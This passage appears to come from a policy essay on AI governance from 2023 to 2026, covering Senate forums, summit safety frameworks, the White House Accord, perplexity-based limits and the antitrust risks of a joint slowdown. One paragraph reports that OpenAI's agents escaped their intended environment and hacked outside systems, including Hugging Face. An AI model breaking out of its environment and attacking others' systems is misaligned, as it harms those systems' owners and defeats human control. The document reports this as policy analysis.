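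The format limited what anyone could learn. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, but they could not ask questions, and no press was present. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* noted that executives' prepared remarks were of limited use to senators who needed to explore the issues. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Leach could study witnesses' testimony at the Senate's public hearings, but much of what we know about the forums comes from participants who chose to talk.

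One such account shows a problem with relying on experts who work in the industry. Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that several people answered zero, and that they were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. Russell is not a neutral witness, since he has argued for years that the risk is serious. The guests also included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, whose employers had warned about extinction.

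Everyone at the first forum raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. In November he said legislation was months away. The senators published a policy road map in May 2024 that called for spending $32 billion a year on AI research, but Congress did not pass a general AI law. People could easily agree that there should be rules because agreeing did not commit them to a particular rule.

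### The AI summits

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain recognising AI's potential for catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold they had set.

Twelve companies published frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues scored against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Even so, the frameworks are the best evidence that discussion among elites can achieve something lasting, because legislators in California and New York later built laws around them.

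A disputed breach of these agreements can go unpunished. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but did not publish a safety report for about three weeks. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments, and it faced no penalty.

The summits moved away from safety. The February 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. A company that had made its promises mainly to please those two governments then had less reason to keep them.

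### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted an international effort because of the same problem described in the race models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory could slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

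OpenAI soon did so, at least partly. It slowed the development of its most advanced models in August, according to NPR's *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* (2026), after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that one company can show restraint despite competition, but OpenAI acted only after an accident. Basu notes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

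In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Amodei published his call for a slowdown the same month. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed it, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The leaders of four competing laboratories now publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, but they had not agreed on how much or on who would verify the slowdown.

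### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Basu, the one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside checks and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". The text includes a reference to future laws or regulations, so it does not rule out stricter measures.

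On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor its models' safety. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing this deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gives 31 January as the date for minimum standards on internal controls.

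These promises are precise, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much harder to tell whether the auditor does a good job. Because each company chooses its own auditor, it is tempted to pick a lenient one, as banks were with credit rating agencies. An auditor could also find a serious problem and have no power to stop a release.

Board oversight is the only part of the accord that comes close to structural change, and its effect will depend on who already controls the board. The accord does not change the existing power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release, or that of Meta's founder to replace directors who object to one.

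### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each limit. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

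A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a measure for such a limit. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model that always narrows the next fragment to two equally likely options has a perplexity of 2, and one that narrows it to four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI measures its models' perplexity on private code excluded from their training and reports the logarithm, called the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

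The measure is practical because it is a single number that improves fairly predictably as a company uses more computing power, so a company could anticipate reaching a limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped establish that pattern in 2020. On 4 December he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but raised several objections.

Each company measures perplexity on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. If Google's test code were more repetitive than OpenAI's, the same model would get a better score at Google. Companies could solve this by having an outside body run one secret test on everyone's models, though they would have to trust that body with access to the models.

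Kaplan's other main objection would remain. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well and can make it much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit based on perplexity would have treated them the same. It would also encourage companies to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

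In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic adds that the measure is easy to game. Neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan and Amodei's November plan both support placing evaluators inside the companies. Without an outside verifier, a rival that suspected OpenAI of cheating would have to accept OpenAI's word or speed up its own development.

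### When a pause looks like a cartel

A joint slowdown could also be illegal. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

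Agreements to pause AI development are legally suspect because a pause can be profitable. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a quarter and spends $4 billion of that developing its next model. If it pauses alone, half its customers leave for rivals with better models.

| What happens | Revenue | Spending on the next model | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company keeps developing | $10 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
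| This company pauses alone | $5 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| Every company pauses | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |

A company loses money if it pauses AI development alone but gains if all its competitors pause too, while its customers pay the same price for a product that has stopped improving. An executive's support for a joint pause is therefore weak evidence that they would make sacrifices. An honest safety agreement would at least look different from a cartel, because it would end once a named safeguard was ready, allow any company that had the safeguard to continue, and not set prices.

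The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will need evidence that the companies agreed, since executives can say similar things without coordinating. American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition. Amodei's call is easier to defend as a request for legislation than as an invitation to rivals to hold back.

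Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of work. Companies can share a method for testing models with little legal risk, but agreeing not to train larger models before a set date would be legally very risky.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). The Chamber is a business group, and its panel was not a representative sample. The antitrust agencies issued similar guidance in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times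 their losses. It would probably be enough to let companies discuss testing, but not enough to let them agree to a joint pause.

Whether AI laboratories can legally slow down together depends partly on who owns them. A single company that owned every frontier laboratory could pause them all without breaking the law against cartels, while separate companies need an exemption or a government order. If society wants both competition and a coordinated pause, a law requiring the pause is the safer route, because companies would not need to make a deal with their rivals.

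### Who would gain from a freeze

Even a legal slowdown might strengthen the leading companies. Critics told NPR that it could consolidate the power of frontier laboratories just as many others were trying to catch up (Allyn 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The effect would depend on how the slowdown was designed. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a test of ability, a smaller rival's scores 80, and each company improves by 5 points a month.

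| Agreement | Leader after six months | Rival after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 110 |
| Everyone stops | 100 | 80 |
| Only the leader stops | 100 | 110 |
| Nobody may pass 105 | 105 | 105 |

The critics are right that freezing every company at its current level would protect the leader, since no rival could overtake it with a better idea. A shared ceiling would let rivals catch up. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling, but a company could pass each limit only by proving that its safeguards work, and large companies can better afford the staff to do that. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and if only American companies stopped, Chinese ones could soon match or overtake them.

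### What large companies leave out

Companies have to admit that a risk exists before they can make and keep promises about it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They then compared the results with the judgements of 272 specialists about which risks were most severe.

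Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the same was true of 62 per cent of the largest 1,000, with a margin of about 8 points either way. Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, or a race that sacrifices safety, although the specialists ranked both among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

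The study provides little evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was a listed company when the researchers drew their sample in December 2025. Leaders of both talk openly about the AI race. A company may also manage a risk without writing about it, or write about it and do nothing. But concentrated power and competition are the risks most closely tied to how the industry is organised, and companies that do not mention them are unlikely to raise them in a private meeting.

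Saeri and colleagues suggest a standard list of risks for companies to report on. They point out that when Britain required listed companies to publish their carbon emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The requirement did not change who owned the companies or how they earned money, but it was a law, so they could not quietly drop it.
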